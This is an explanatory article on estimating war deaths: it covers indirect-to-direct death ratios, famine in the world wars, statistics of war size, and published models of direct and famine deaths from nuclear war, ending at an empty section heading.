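Ratios of indirect to direct deaths vary widely between wars, and the difference between Gaza and Congo in 2006–07 comes mostly from the rate at which weapons killed people. In Congo, hunger and disease killed about 9.5 more people per 1,000 a year than the sub-Saharan African average, about three times the excess in Gaza. But weapons killed about 27 people per 1,000 a year in Gaza, around 250 times the rate of 0.1 in Congo.

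| War | Indirect deaths per direct death | How researchers got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 | Named list of 13,517 dead |
| Gaza, to January 2025 | 0.11 | Household survey |
| Iraq, 2003–11 | 0.5 | Household survey |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.5 | Small surveys and incident data |
| Yemen, to 2021 | 1.5 | UN model |
| South Sudan, 2013–18 | 1.0 | Model fitted to surveys |
| Darfur, 2003–08 | 3.8 | Surveys combined |
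| Congo, 2006–07 | 20 to 90, depending on the baseline | Household survey |

The two Yemen figures differ by a factor of three, although they cover much of the same war.

### The Costs of War estimate

The most quoted death toll for the post-9/11 wars also comes from the multiplier of four. The Costs of War project at Brown University puts direct deaths in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen at 905,000 to 940,000. Savell multiplied that range by four to estimate 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths, for a total of 4.5 to 4.7 million. The total covers only those war zones, though people sometimes take it for a worldwide figure.

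Savell acknowledges that Afghanistan has had no complete census in decades, that reliable pre-war death rates do not exist, and that researchers increasingly agree no general ratio fits every war. Savell still uses four indirect deaths for each direct death, arguing that a lower ratio in Iraq and higher ones in Afghanistan and Yemen should roughly balance out.

The report's own evidence doesn't support an average of four indirect deaths per direct death. It gives ratios of 1.5 for Yemen and 0.5 for Iraq, and suggests that Iraq's would still be low with three times as many indirect deaths. Iraq accounts for roughly 300,000 of the direct deaths, which would imply 1.2 million indirect deaths at a ratio of four, 450,000 at 1.5 and 150,000 at 0.5. For the average to be four, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Syria would need a ratio well above that, and nobody has measured one there.

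Savell also chose not to separate the wars' effects from those of sanctions, drought and misrule. The total is better read as a rough estimate of deaths in which war played some part than as a count of people who would otherwise have lived. The wars may have caused millions of indirect deaths, but the number could be well under half the published total.

### Hunger in the two world wars

The world wars are a better guide than Congo or Darfur to another war between industrial states, although historians' totals are much rougher than survey results. Lizzie Collingham estimates in *The Taste of War*, her history of food in the Second World War, that at least 20 million people died of starvation, malnutrition and associated diseases. That is about as many as the 19.5 million who died in military service.

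Military deaths can't be added to deaths from hunger and disease, because some soldiers are counted in both totals. About 3 million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, most of them from hunger, cold and disease. The Japanese historian Akira Fujiwara estimated that hunger and related illness killed more than half of Japan's 2.3 million military dead.

Most estimates of the Second World War's death toll lie between 60 and 80 million. If hunger killed 20 million people and violence killed nearly all the others, between a third and a half as many people died of hunger as of violence. Including deaths from epidemics unconnected with hunger would raise the ratio somewhat, but it would still be far below four indirect deaths for each violent one.

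Hunger killed the most people where armies or governments took food away or kept it from arriving. Around a million people died in the siege of Leningrad, most of them from starvation. In Bengal, then under British rule, between 2 and 3 million people died in the famine that began in 1943. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, wartime inflation had made the remaining rice too expensive for labourers, and the authorities were slow to send relief. Very few of the dead had been near the fighting. Britain had imported more than half its food before the war, but it rationed food and suffered no famine.

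In the First World War, the British naval blockade and the German government's poor management of supplies left German cities hungry. German health officials claimed in December 1918 that the blockade had killed 763,000 civilians, but a study ten years later put the number at 424,000. About 2 million German soldiers died, so between 0.2 and 0.4 civilians died of hunger for each soldier who died. Hunger was far worse in Mount Lebanon, then part of the Ottoman Empire, where blockade, locusts and requisitioning starved perhaps 200,000 people, by some estimates half the population.

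The civilian share of war deaths differs from the indirect share, though people sometimes use it as a stand-in. It includes civilians killed directly by bombs and leaves out soldiers who die indirectly, for example of typhus. *Estimating the Number of Civilian Casualties in Modern Armed Conflicts*, a review of published counts, puts the civilian share at 15% in the First World War, 65% in the Second and more than 90% in the wars of the 1990s. Much of the rise from the First World War to the Second came from genocide, massacres and air raids. The 15% figure also seems to leave out most of the people who starved. The Oxford scholar Adam Roberts examined the origins of the 90% figure in 2010 and found no good data to support it.

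### Does the 1918 influenza count?

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed an estimated 17 million to 50 million people, and some researchers think it could have killed 100 million. Roughly 9 million soldiers died in the First World War. The number of indirect deaths for each soldier who died is more than five if the war caused 50 million influenza deaths, and probably below one if it caused none.

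The war helped spread the virus. Camps and troopships packed young men together, and influenza and pneumonia killed about 45,000 American soldiers, compared with 53,000 who died in combat. Censors in the warring countries also played down the outbreak, which left people less able to protect themselves. But the pandemic also killed around 300,000 people in neutral Spain and Sweden, and more than 10 million in India, where the monsoon failed that year.

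Nobody can show that most of the people who died in the 1918 influenza pandemic would have lived without the First World War. The virus spread so easily that it would probably have gone around the world on ordinary ships, perhaps more slowly and perhaps in a milder form. It makes more sense to leave the pandemic out of the war's toll and state separately that the war made it worse by an unknown amount. That amount could be large, since even a tenth of the pandemic's estimated 50 million deaths would be 5 million, more than half the number of soldiers killed.

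### What statistics of war size leave out

Researchers who study how often very large wars happen need long lists of wars with comparable death tolls. The best-known list, from the Correlates of War project, covers wars between states since 1816 and counts only the deaths of military personnel, including those who died of wounds or of disease at the front. Its figure for the Second World War is about 16.6 million, roughly a quarter of the whole toll, and leaves out the civilians who were murdered, bombed or starved.

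In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset used this list to study 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He found that wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths follow a power law, a pattern in which the chance of a war at least ten times as large always falls by the same factor:

P(at least x battle deaths) ∝ x^(−0.53)

Under this formula, a war ten times as large is about 30% as likely. Clauset concluded that the absence of great wars since 1945 would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

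If every war killed the same number of people indirectly for each battle death, counting total deaths instead of battle deaths would make every war larger but leave the exponent unchanged. The exponent changes if the ratio of total deaths to battle deaths depends on the size of the war. For example, if total deaths rise with battle deaths to the power of 1.2, so that bigger wars kill proportionally more civilians, the exponent falls from 0.53 to 0.44. The chance that a war is at least a thousand times the minimum size then rises from 2.6% to 4.7%. If the ratio falls as wars get larger, the largest tolls become less likely. Data on battle deaths alone cannot show how the ratio changes with war size.

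Clauset also extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths and estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for one. No alliance has ever fielded close to a billion soldiers, so most of the dead in such a war would have to be civilians, whom the data don't count. The forecast is meaningful only if total deaths follow the same curve. The data also cover only wars between states, so they leave out civil wars such as China's Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which killed 20 million people or more, mostly through hunger and disease.

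In a 2016 paper, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb analysed 565 conflicts over two thousand years, using low, middle and high estimates from many histories and scaling the death tolls to today's population. They found that the average death toll of past wars badly understates the danger from the largest ones, and they found no clear trend towards peace.

Cirillo and Taleb's sources, however, differ in whom they count as a war's victims. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, the highest death tolls are based on a fall in the registered population from about 53 million to 17 million. That fall includes people who starved, people who fled, and people the government could no longer count. Cirillo and Taleb's results held up when they varied each toll between its low and high estimates. This test deals well with random errors, but it doesn't help if the old tolls include famine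 deaths and the modern ones mostly don't, because that difference consistently makes ancient wars look larger.

### Why the ratio does not carry over

A multiplier of four greatly overestimates indirect deaths in the Second World War. Violence killed at least 40 million people, so the multiplier predicts 160 million indirect deaths, about eight times Collingham's figure for hunger. Applying it only to the 16.6 million battle deaths gives a total of 83 million, close to the upper estimates of the real toll. The match is a coincidence, because most of the deaths beyond those in battle were from murders, massacres and bombings, which count as direct deaths.

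Industrial countries have few peacetime deaths from infections and childbirth for a war to increase, and their weapons kill much faster than the rifles and machetes of a poor country's civil war. Both factors lower the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. But many more of their people than of Congo's are old or depend on dialysis, insulin or heart drugs, and their cities rely on electricity and daily food deliveries. Jawad and colleagues attribute 6 million of the 29.4 million deaths in their estimate to non-communicable diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. A long war that destroyed power grids could therefore kill many people in ways that would barely show up in surveys from poor countries.

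Using a multiplier also means assuming that indirect deaths rise and fall with direct deaths. They did not in Bengal, where people starved because of battles and decisions elsewhere. A war between large exporters of grain, fuel or fertiliser could raise food prices enough to starve people in countries that took no part in it. The number who starved would depend much more on trade, stocks and relief than on how many soldiers died. To estimate it, researchers would have to work out how much food each country would lose and who could still afford to eat.

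## How many people would a nuclear war kill directly?

Researchers estimate direct deaths in a nuclear war by placing simulated explosions on a population map and applying the death rates from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons. For the wars that modellers still study, estimates range from 27 million to 360 million deaths. Each estimate assumes that a particular war takes place. They differ mostly because the teams assume different numbers of weapons would hit cities.

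### How the calculation works

A nuclear explosion releases about half its energy as a blast wave, 35% as heat and 15% as radiation. Most studies don't try to separate the people each one would kill. They use the overall share of people who die at each distance from ground zero, the point on the ground below the explosion. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, fitted a curve to records from Hiroshima, where the bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons (the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT):

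share killed = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Here r is the distance from ground zero in kilometres, and σ, which sets the width of the curve, is 1.15 km for a bomb of that size. The curve gives a death rate of 69% at one kilometre, 22% at two and 3% at three. The death toll is the death rate at each distance multiplied by the number of people there, summed over all distances.

If people were spread evenly, the sum would simplify to 2πσ² times the population density, so the bomb would kill as many people as live on 8.3 square kilometres. At 80,000 people per square kilometre, as in the densest parts of South Asian cities, it would kill about 665,000 people. At 1,300, the density of San Jose in California in the 1980s, it would kill about 11,000.

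A bigger weapon kills people over a larger area, but researchers disagree about how much larger. Toon and colleagues assume that the deadly area grows in proportion to the yield, as the area of fire does. The area of heavy blast damage grows more slowly. By the National Academies' figures, a one-megaton weapon has 50 times the yield of a 20-kiloton one but produces the same destructive pressure over only about 14 times the area. Estimates that scale the deadly area with fire are 2.5 to 4 times higher than those that scale it with blast.

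The height of the explosion also matters. Blast and fire from a weapon that explodes on the ground cover about half the area they would if it exploded in the air, but a ground burst also sucks up soil, which comes down as radioactive fallout.

### One bomb on one city

Toon, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* that a 15-kiloton airburst over the most densely populated urban area in Pakistan could kill about 700,000 people and injure another 300,000. A 100-kiloton airburst over the same area could kill about 2 million and injure 1.5 million. The larger bomb has nearly seven times the yield but would kill only about three times as many people, because the larger area it affects includes thinly populated suburbs.

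Changing the target can matter more. The hundredth-densest target in Pakistan has at most 8,500 people per square kilometre, so by the formula above the 15-kiloton bomb would kill about 70,000 people there, a tenth as many. One team estimated 2.9 million deaths from Hiroshima-sized bombs on ten big Indian and Pakistani cities, while Toon and colleagues got 4.3 million in 2007 by aiming at the ten densest areas instead.

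A 2007 calculation, which used an older population map, gave 503,000 deaths from an airburst over the densest part of Pakistan. A ground burst there would kill 249,000 people by blast and fire and 103,000 by fallout.

The Hiroshima data are a smaller source of uncertainty. A second set of death rates from the city gives a σ of 1.0 km, which lowers the estimated death tolls by about a quarter. The calculations also assume that nobody evacuates or shelters, and that people in modern buildings die at the same rates as people in Japanese houses did in 1945.

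### The published tolls

The estimate of 27 million deaths assumes that India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons of 15 kilotons over the other's most densely populated areas. The team's first estimate, which used an older population map, was 22 million. In 2019 Toon and colleagues also modelled a larger war, in which 150 weapons hit Indian cities and 100 hit Pakistani ones. They assumed that India would keep 100 weapons back to deter China and that about 15% of the long-range weapons launched would fail.

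The estimate of 360 million deaths assumes that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each explode over cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. The scenario goes back to *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008), in which the United States aims 1,100 weapons at Russia and another 1,100 at China.

*Plan A* (Glaser 2022), by a separate group at Princeton University, simulates a war between Russia and NATO. The war escalates from warning shots to about 480 warheads against troops and bases in Europe, which kill or injure 2.6 million people. NATO then fires 600 warheads at Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia launches its own missiles before it loses them, causing another 3.4 million casualties. Finally, each side fires 5 to 10 warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres. This last phase takes 45 minutes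 and causes 85.3 million of the war's 91.5 million casualties. Of the total, 34.1 million are deaths and 57.4 million are injuries.

The Princeton team got its death tolls from NUKEMAP, an online calculator of weapon effects, and counted only acute deaths, according to the project description on the news site YubaNet. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation is not meant as a forecast.

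| Assumed war | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kt | 50 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kt | almost 100 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kt | 125 million |
| Russia–NATO (Plan A) | 300 to 600 | 34 million |
| Major powers | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million |

Famine models for some of these same wars give between 255 million and 5.3 billion people without food.

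The Princeton toll and the 360 million are fairly consistent when divided by the number of weapons. Plan A would kill roughly 57,000 to 114,000 people for each warhead aimed at a city, and the 4,400-weapon war would kill about 82,000 per weapon. The 100 small bombs on India and Pakistan would kill far more each, about 270,000, because they fall only on extremely crowded places. So the toll of a war between the major powers depends mainly on how many warheads would hit cities.

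### How many weapons, and aimed at what?

Strategists call an attack on cities and industry "countervalue" and an attack on military forces "counterforce". The National Academies' committee assumed that most warheads would go to military targets, to stop the enemy from firing again, and that most of those targets lie outside cities. The committee intended its four scenarios as plausible starting points for modellers and did not assign them probabilities.

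| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 100 kt to 1 Mt |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 100 kt to 1 Mt |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 20 kt |
| Single demonstration | 1 | 0 | 20 kt |

The three larger scenarios use roughly half of the relevant arsenals. The National Academies consider this more likely than the use of every weapon, which some earlier studies assumed. An enemy would destroy some weapons before launch, defences would stop others, some would fail, and commanders would hold some in reserve. The committee warns that the actual death toll could be more than double its estimates or less than half.

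The committee did not calculate death tolls, but the averages above allow a rough estimate. At 82,000 deaths each, the 400 urban warheads in the largest war would kill about 33 million people, close to the Plan A estimate. At 270,000 deaths each, the 20 urban warheads in the India–Pakistan war would kill about 5 million, or perhaps twice that if they hit the densest districts. Toon and colleagues estimate 50 million or more deaths because they assume 250 weapons hit cities.

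The 4,400-weapon war now looks like an extreme case. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals until February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as the National Academies note. The combined limit of 3,100 is lower than the number exploded over cities alone in the scenario. But both countries also have warheads in storage, and China's arsenal is growing, so such a war is still physically possible. A United Nations scientific panel is updating the assessment of what a nuclear war would do, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work on disarmament.

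A large nuclear war would kill millions of people directly even if the attackers did not target cities. In the 1980s, researchers estimated that 3,000 Soviet warheads aimed at American strategic targets would kill 7 to 19 million people at once by blast and fire, because many of the targets were close to cities. Attacks on missile silos in open country would also endanger people far away, because destroying silos takes explosions at or near the ground, and wind can carry the fallout a long way. Glaser cites an estimate that an attack on the Kozelsk missile field, about 150 miles from Moscow, would kill several million people in the region.

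### Fallout and untreated injuries

Fallout deaths are on the border between direct and indirect. Someone who leaves a cellar to look for water and receives a fatal dose of radiation dies partly because the taps ran dry. Classified by the fatal injury, the death is direct, because radiation from the weapon caused it. But the tolls in the first table exclude fallout, as does the National Academies' report.

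Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide to fallout because both bombs exploded more than 500 metres above the ground. The highest fallout dose was about 0.02 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) in Hiroshima and 0.24 gray in Nagasaki, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* from Japan's Radiation Effects Research Foundation. Without medical care, a dose of around 2.5 gray kills half of the people who receive it.

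In the National Academies' largest scenario, 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads explode at low altitude or on the ground. Cold War studies of counterforce attacks on the United States put deaths at 2 to 20 million, mostly from fallout. Toon and colleagues modelled airbursts in their India–Pakistan war, but they think fallout from ground bursts could kill more people. Published estimates of direct deaths are therefore probably too low for any war with many ground bursts, by an amount that depends on the winds and on how many people find shelter.

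Untreated injuries are the other border case. RERF's *Acute Death Due to Radiation* gives the radiation dose that kills half of those exposed as 2.5 gray, rising to 5 or more with extensive medical care. Plan A leaves 57.4 million people injured. In Toon and colleagues' Pakistani example, about 40% of injuries are severe, and a 1982 study of a world nuclear war assumed that about three in five of the seriously injured would soon die. Applying both shares to Plan A would add about 14 million deaths, bringing its toll to around 48 million.

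The same addition would double-count some deaths in the India–Pakistan figures. Toon and colleagues call those deaths immediate, but their estimate uses Hiroshima death rates that count deaths up to about a year after the bombing. Those rates already include people who died slowly of burns, wounds and radiation sickness, with whatever care was available.

The Radiation Effects Research Foundation could not divide the deaths in the first few weeks after the atomic bombings into those caused by radiation, injuries and burns, because the people closest to the explosions suffered all three. Within a kilometre of ground zero in Nagasaki, 96.7% of people with burns died, as did 94.1% of people with no apparent injury, according to Nagasaki University's *The Effects of the Nagasaki Atomic Bombing on the Human Body*. Many of the people who burned to death would have died of radiation anyway. Separate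 tolls for blast, fire and radiation would therefore count some people more than once and add up to more than the number of dead.

### When to stop counting

By an early American estimate, about 45,000 people died in Hiroshima on the day of the bombing and another 19,000 over the next four months. Counting only the first day's deaths would therefore miss about 30% of the total.

Later estimates are much higher. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published totals for the two cities together cluster around 110,000 and 210,000. The lower figure comes from the US military in the 1940s. The higher one comes from Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s, who added groups that the first investigators had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. Both cover deaths within several months, so the gap comes from different counts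 of who was in the cities and has little to do with the cut-off date. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two. RERF's estimate for Hiroshima alone ranges from 90,000 to 166,000, partly because whole families died and left nobody to report them.

Hiroshima's official death toll is about 140,000 by the end of December 1945. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Why don't we know the exact death toll from the bombing?*, school textbooks also give a figure of more than 200,000 after five years. That figure measures the bomb's toll only if it excludes deaths from other causes during those five years.

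Cancers that appeared later add little to the death toll. RERF estimates that radiation caused about 1,900 cancers among survivors of the two bombings up to 2000. Radiation also caused deaths from other diseases, perhaps 50% to 100% as many as from cancer. Together they come to less than 2% of the higher estimate of deaths in 1945, although some survivors are still developing cancers because of the bombs.

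A war with heavy fallout would cause far more late cancers. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered an attack on the United States with 3,325 weapons, some of them ground bursts. Its tables, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, show 1 to 5.5 million later cancer deaths inside the country. Even the low figure is nearly five times the higher estimate of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

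## How does a model get from burning cities to billions without food?

Researchers estimate in stages how many people a nuclear war might leave without food. They calculate how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, how much that soot would cool and darken farmland, how much food would still grow, and how many people that food could feed. In the best-known calculation, a war between the United States and Russia leaves 5.3 billion people without food. For the smallest war in that study, the result depends more on an assumption about trade than on the cooling.

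### The Cold War origin of the estimate

Early studies of nuclear war concentrated on blast, fire and fallout, though some officials also worried about hunger elsewhere. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, an American government text written before the discovery of nuclear winter and reproduced by Atomic Archive, warned that countries far from the fighting could suffer because a growing share of humanity relied on imported food. It still predicted that most of the suffering would fall on the countries under attack.

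In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, published in the same journal that year, concluded that in the cold and darkness, farms and wild ecosystems might produce very little for a year or more. Survivors would face starvation, and the consequences would be severe even in places that no bomb had hit.

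In 1985, about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, brought together by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), reached a consensus that mass starvation after a nuclear war would probably kill more people than blast, heat, radiation or fallout. *Nuclear Famine* (Harwell and Harwell, 1986), a summary by two of the study's leading contributors, put direct deaths at several hundred million and indirect deaths at one to four billion, when the world had fewer than 5 billion people.

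The estimated number of people without food is so large because crops are sensitive to cold. Average cooling of 3 °C would end wheat growing in western Canada. One or two nights below 15 °C at the wrong moment can stop rice from forming grain, even though the plants survive.

Cropper and Harwell (1985), in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, converted lost harvests into lost people for 15 countries with 63% of the world's population. Their formula was simple:

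People supported = calories available in a year ÷ (365 × calories each person needs a day)

Cropper and Harwell set the daily need at 2,000 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels), of which 1,500 came from grain. They assumed that imports stopped, that nobody fed grain to animals, and that each country fed as many people as it could keep alive for the whole year and gave the rest nothing. They called such sharing highly unlikely but assumed it because it gives the largest possible number of survivors.

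The same arithmetic shows how long stored grain would last. India had an estimated 10.8 million tonnes left just before a harvest, enough to feed its people for 34 days at 1,500 kcal of grain each a day. The United States had enough for about two years.

Harwell and Harwell (1985), in *Integration of Effects on Human Populations*, combined the results for the years after food stores ran out. With no cooling, but without imports and with less fuel and fertiliser, the 15 countries could support between 60% and 130% of their people. The upper figure exceeds 100% because people would eat the grain now fed to animals. With cooling of 1 to 5 °C and 10% to 50% less rain, the range fell to between 30% and 80%. If the same range applied to the world's 4.7 billion people, roughly 0.9 to 3.3 billion would not have enough food. Even if the climate stayed the same, Japan's farms could support only about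 half its people.

SCOPE's scientists calculated how many people the world could feed if crops fell by various amounts. They did not predict that these harvests would fail, and they deliberately did not tie the results to a particular war. The figure of one to four billion therefore applies only if crops fail widely. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Mark Harwell also said that more people would die in India than in the United States and the Soviet Union combined, because smoke would disrupt the monsoon.

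IPPNW (2013), an international federation of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, later used a different method to estimate that a limited nuclear war in South Asia would threaten well over two billion people with famine. It added 870 million people who were already chronically malnourished, several hundred million who lived in countries dependent on imported food, and more than a billion people in China. The total is the number of people at risk of hunger and does not show how many would have nothing to eat.

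### From soot to lost harvests

*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) replaced SCOPE's assumed crop losses with simulated ones. It starts with six amounts of stratospheric soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, that earlier studies had estimated for particular wars. The five smaller amounts come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from the 4,400-weapon war between the major powers. Researchers dispute whether burning cities would produce that much soot, but the rest of the calculation can be followed without resolving that dispute.

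The simulated war lasts one week, starting on 15 May. Soot rises into the upper atmosphere, spreads around the world and absorbs sunlight. A climate model calculates the effect on temperature, rain and light. Average temperatures on the world's farmland fall by up to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot and up to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now in the last ice age. The cold is worst one to two years after the war and lasts more than a decade.

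A crop model then uses this weather to simulate maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. Cold delays ripening, so many crops fail to mature before the season ends. With 5 Tg of soot, the world's farms produce about 7% fewer calories from these crops over the first five years, which would be a bigger drop than any since UN records began in 1961. The loss reaches about 50% with 47 Tg, and about 90% with 150 Tg in the third and fourth years. Xia and colleagues don't simulate fruit, vegetables and other crops, so they apply each country's average loss to them.

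Food production falls most in northern countries. With 16 Tg of soot, the food supplied by crops and, to a small extent, sea fish falls in the second year by 80% in Canada, 64% in Russia and 48% in China, but by only 2% in India.

Fish cannot make up the difference because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat. The sea cools more slowly than the land, but the growth of plankton, which feeds marine life, still drops by 3% to 37%. Production of meat, milk and eggs falls in proportion to the grass and feed crops available for animals.

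### From harvests to people

The next step is to convert harvests into calories for each country's people. Xia and colleagues assume that all international trade stops, so food-exporting countries keep their food. For each food, they multiply the calories people now get from it by the country's own production and divide by the amount the country uses. If a country gets 1,000 kcal per person a day from wheat, uses 10 million tonnes and grows 4 million, it keeps 400 kcal. If it grows 20 million tonnes and uses 10 million, it has 2,000 kcal. This is why big exporters can gain food in a small war. With 5 Tg of soot, and if half the grain now fed to animals goes to people, the United States has 71% more calories than in 2010 and France 59% more.

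They also assume that people eat all the stored food in Year 1, so the count is for Year 2. If the war began late in the year, stores would last into Year 2 and the same shortage would arrive a year later.

Finally, they divide the food within each country as Cropper and Harwell did. Some people get 1,911 kcal a day, enough for an underweight population to stay alive and keep working, and the others get nothing. In a country of 50 million with 1,338 kcal a day per person, the food supports 35 million and leaves 15 million with none. If the average is above 1,911 kcal, everyone is fed.

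| Soot if this war happens | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food, end of Year 2 | People without food per direct death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 9 |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 18 |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1,426 million | 15 |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2,081 million | 16 |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2,512 million | 15 |
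| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5,341 million | 15 |

Between 9 and 18 people are without food for each person killed directly. The ratio stays near 15 in the larger wars because direct deaths and soot both rise with the number and size of the weapons that hit cities.

The paper's widely repeated statement that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people applies only to the two largest of its five scenarios for such a war, in which 250 or 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit cities.

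The number of people without food also rises more slowly as the amount of soot grows. Each extra teragram adds about 61 million people between 5 and 16 Tg, but about 27 million between 47 and 150 Tg, because many countries have already lost nearly all their crops. The same error in the soot estimate therefore changes the result more for smaller wars.

In the India–Pakistan wars, about half of the people without food live in China (468 million of 926 million with 16 Tg of soot, and a similar share with 27 and 37 Tg). Nobody in India or Pakistan is without food in any of these three cases, although the weapons explode there. In the crop model, Pakistan's harvest grows by about a quarter with 16 Tg. Xia and colleagues leave out wrecked roads, radioactive land and broken supply chains in the countries at war, and say that their results apply only to the effects of soot on places far from the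 fighting.

In the largest war, about 720 million people are without food in India, compared with 449 million in the United States and Russia together, a pattern similar to what SCOPE's scientists expected. India's harvests fall by about 65%, less than those of the other two countries, but far more people depend on them.

### What "without food" means

Xia and colleagues describe the same numbers in several ways. They list people "without food" in their main table, write that billions "could die" in their abstract, and label the figures in their supplementary tables as numbers who "would die from starvation". Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* described 5 billion people as "on the brink of death". "Without food" is the most accurate description, because the researchers did not simulate deaths.

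Deaths could be lower than this figure, even though it assumes perfect sharing, which keeps the largest number of people on the full ration of 1,911 kcal. People can live for some time on less while losing weight, and the study puts the energy that a resting body uses at about 1,145 kcal. But feeding more people on smaller rations would help little after the largest war. The food in that scenario supports about 1.36 billion people, and a ration of 1,500 kcal could stretch it to at most 1.73 billion, which would still leave about 5 billion without food.

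The model's assumption of perfect sharing also removes hunger that already exists. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world grew more than enough food for everyone. In the model, nobody in India goes without food until soot reaches 47 Tg, because the country's average stays above 1,911 kcal. IPPNW started from the people who were already hungry and reached two billion for a war in which Xia and colleagues find 255 million without food. The IPPNW figure counts people who might eat too little but survive, and the Xia figure ignores unequal sharing within countries. The number who would die probably lies between them if trade stopped and little else changed, but neither method shows where.

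The count also covers only one year. After the largest war, harvests are about 82% below normal in Year 2 and about 90% below in Years 3 and 4, so the remaining crop shrinks by nearly half. If the number of people it could feed fell in proportion, only about 740 million would still have food, and nearly 6 billion would not.

All the counts use 2010 populations, which total about 6.7 billion people in the countries covered. The 5.3 billion without food are 80% of that total and include people the weapons would already have killed.

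### The shortage before any cooling

Xia and colleagues also calculated how many people could be fed if trade stopped but there were no soot. Harvests stay at their 2010 level, and each country has to live on what it grows. The food supports 94.8% of the population, leaving 5.2%, about 350 million people, without food even without any cooling.

The researchers show this baseline of 350 million on a chart, but the totals in their main table include it without listing it separately. It is larger than the 255 million for the smallest war, so it can't be subtracted from that figure. The two figures rest on different assumptions: the 255 million assumes that people eat half of the grain that now feeds animals, while the 350 million assumes that animals go on eating it. If animals are fed as now, the figure for the smallest war, which produces 5 Tg of soot, is 409 million.

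| Soot | Without food, animals fed as now (millions) | Increase over no soot (millions) | Half of feed grain goes to people, half to animals (millions) | Half of feed grain goes to people, no animals kept (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 409 | about 60 | 255 | 335 |
| 16 Tg | 1,249 | about 900 | 926 | 1,122 |
| 27 Tg | 1,798 | about 1,450 | 1,426 | 1,579 |
| 37 Tg | 2,364 | about 2,020 | 2,081 | 2,239 |
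| 47 Tg | 2,812 | about 2,460 | 2,512 | 2,675 |
| 150 Tg | 5,442 | about 5,090 | 5,341 | 5,413 |

After the smallest war, the end of trade alone would account for about 85% of the people without food. The cold adds about 60 million people, or two for each direct death. In the larger wars, the end of trade accounts for little of the total, and the cold leaves 14 to 17 people without food for each direct death.

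With 5 Tg of soot, Saudi Arabia's harvest rises by 6%, yet 19 million of its 27 million people are without food. Japan's harvest falls by only 7%, yet 77 million of its 127 million people are without food.

When Xia and colleagues assume that international trade continues, the smallest war they model leaves between 4 and 17 million people without food, depending on how animal feed is used. That is fewer than the 27 million people the weapons kill directly. With 16 Tg of soot, the number without food is still above 600 million, and with 150 Tg it is almost the same with or without trade.

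If people starved because a nuclear war stopped the food trade, their deaths would still be indirect. But Xia and colleagues simulate the cold, whereas they assume that trade stops. The claim that a small nuclear war would starve far more people than its weapons would kill depends mostly on that assumption.

### Animal feed and wasted food

Most of the world's maize and soybeans go to animals, which return only some of the calories as meat, milk and eggs. The study's headline figures are based on people eating half of the feed grain. With 5 Tg of soot, this cuts the number of people without food from 409 million to 255 million worldwide, and from 66 million to none in China. The United States has even more grain to divert. With 27 Tg of soot, diverting half of it cuts the number of Americans without food from 115 million to none.

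Slaughtering all the animals gives a worse result than keeping some, because in that version people still eat only half of the feed grain and no animals are left to eat the rest. The three sets of figures therefore do not run from worst to best, and the headline figures are the lowest of the three.

Redirecting animal feed to people reduces the number without food by 38% after a war that produces 5 Tg of soot, but by only 2% after the largest war, which produces 150 Tg, because too little grain grows.

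Eliminating household food waste would also make little difference after the 150 Tg war. Households throw away about 20% of their food on average. If they ate that food instead, 5.08 billion people would be without food rather than 5.34 billion.

### What Xia and colleagues left out

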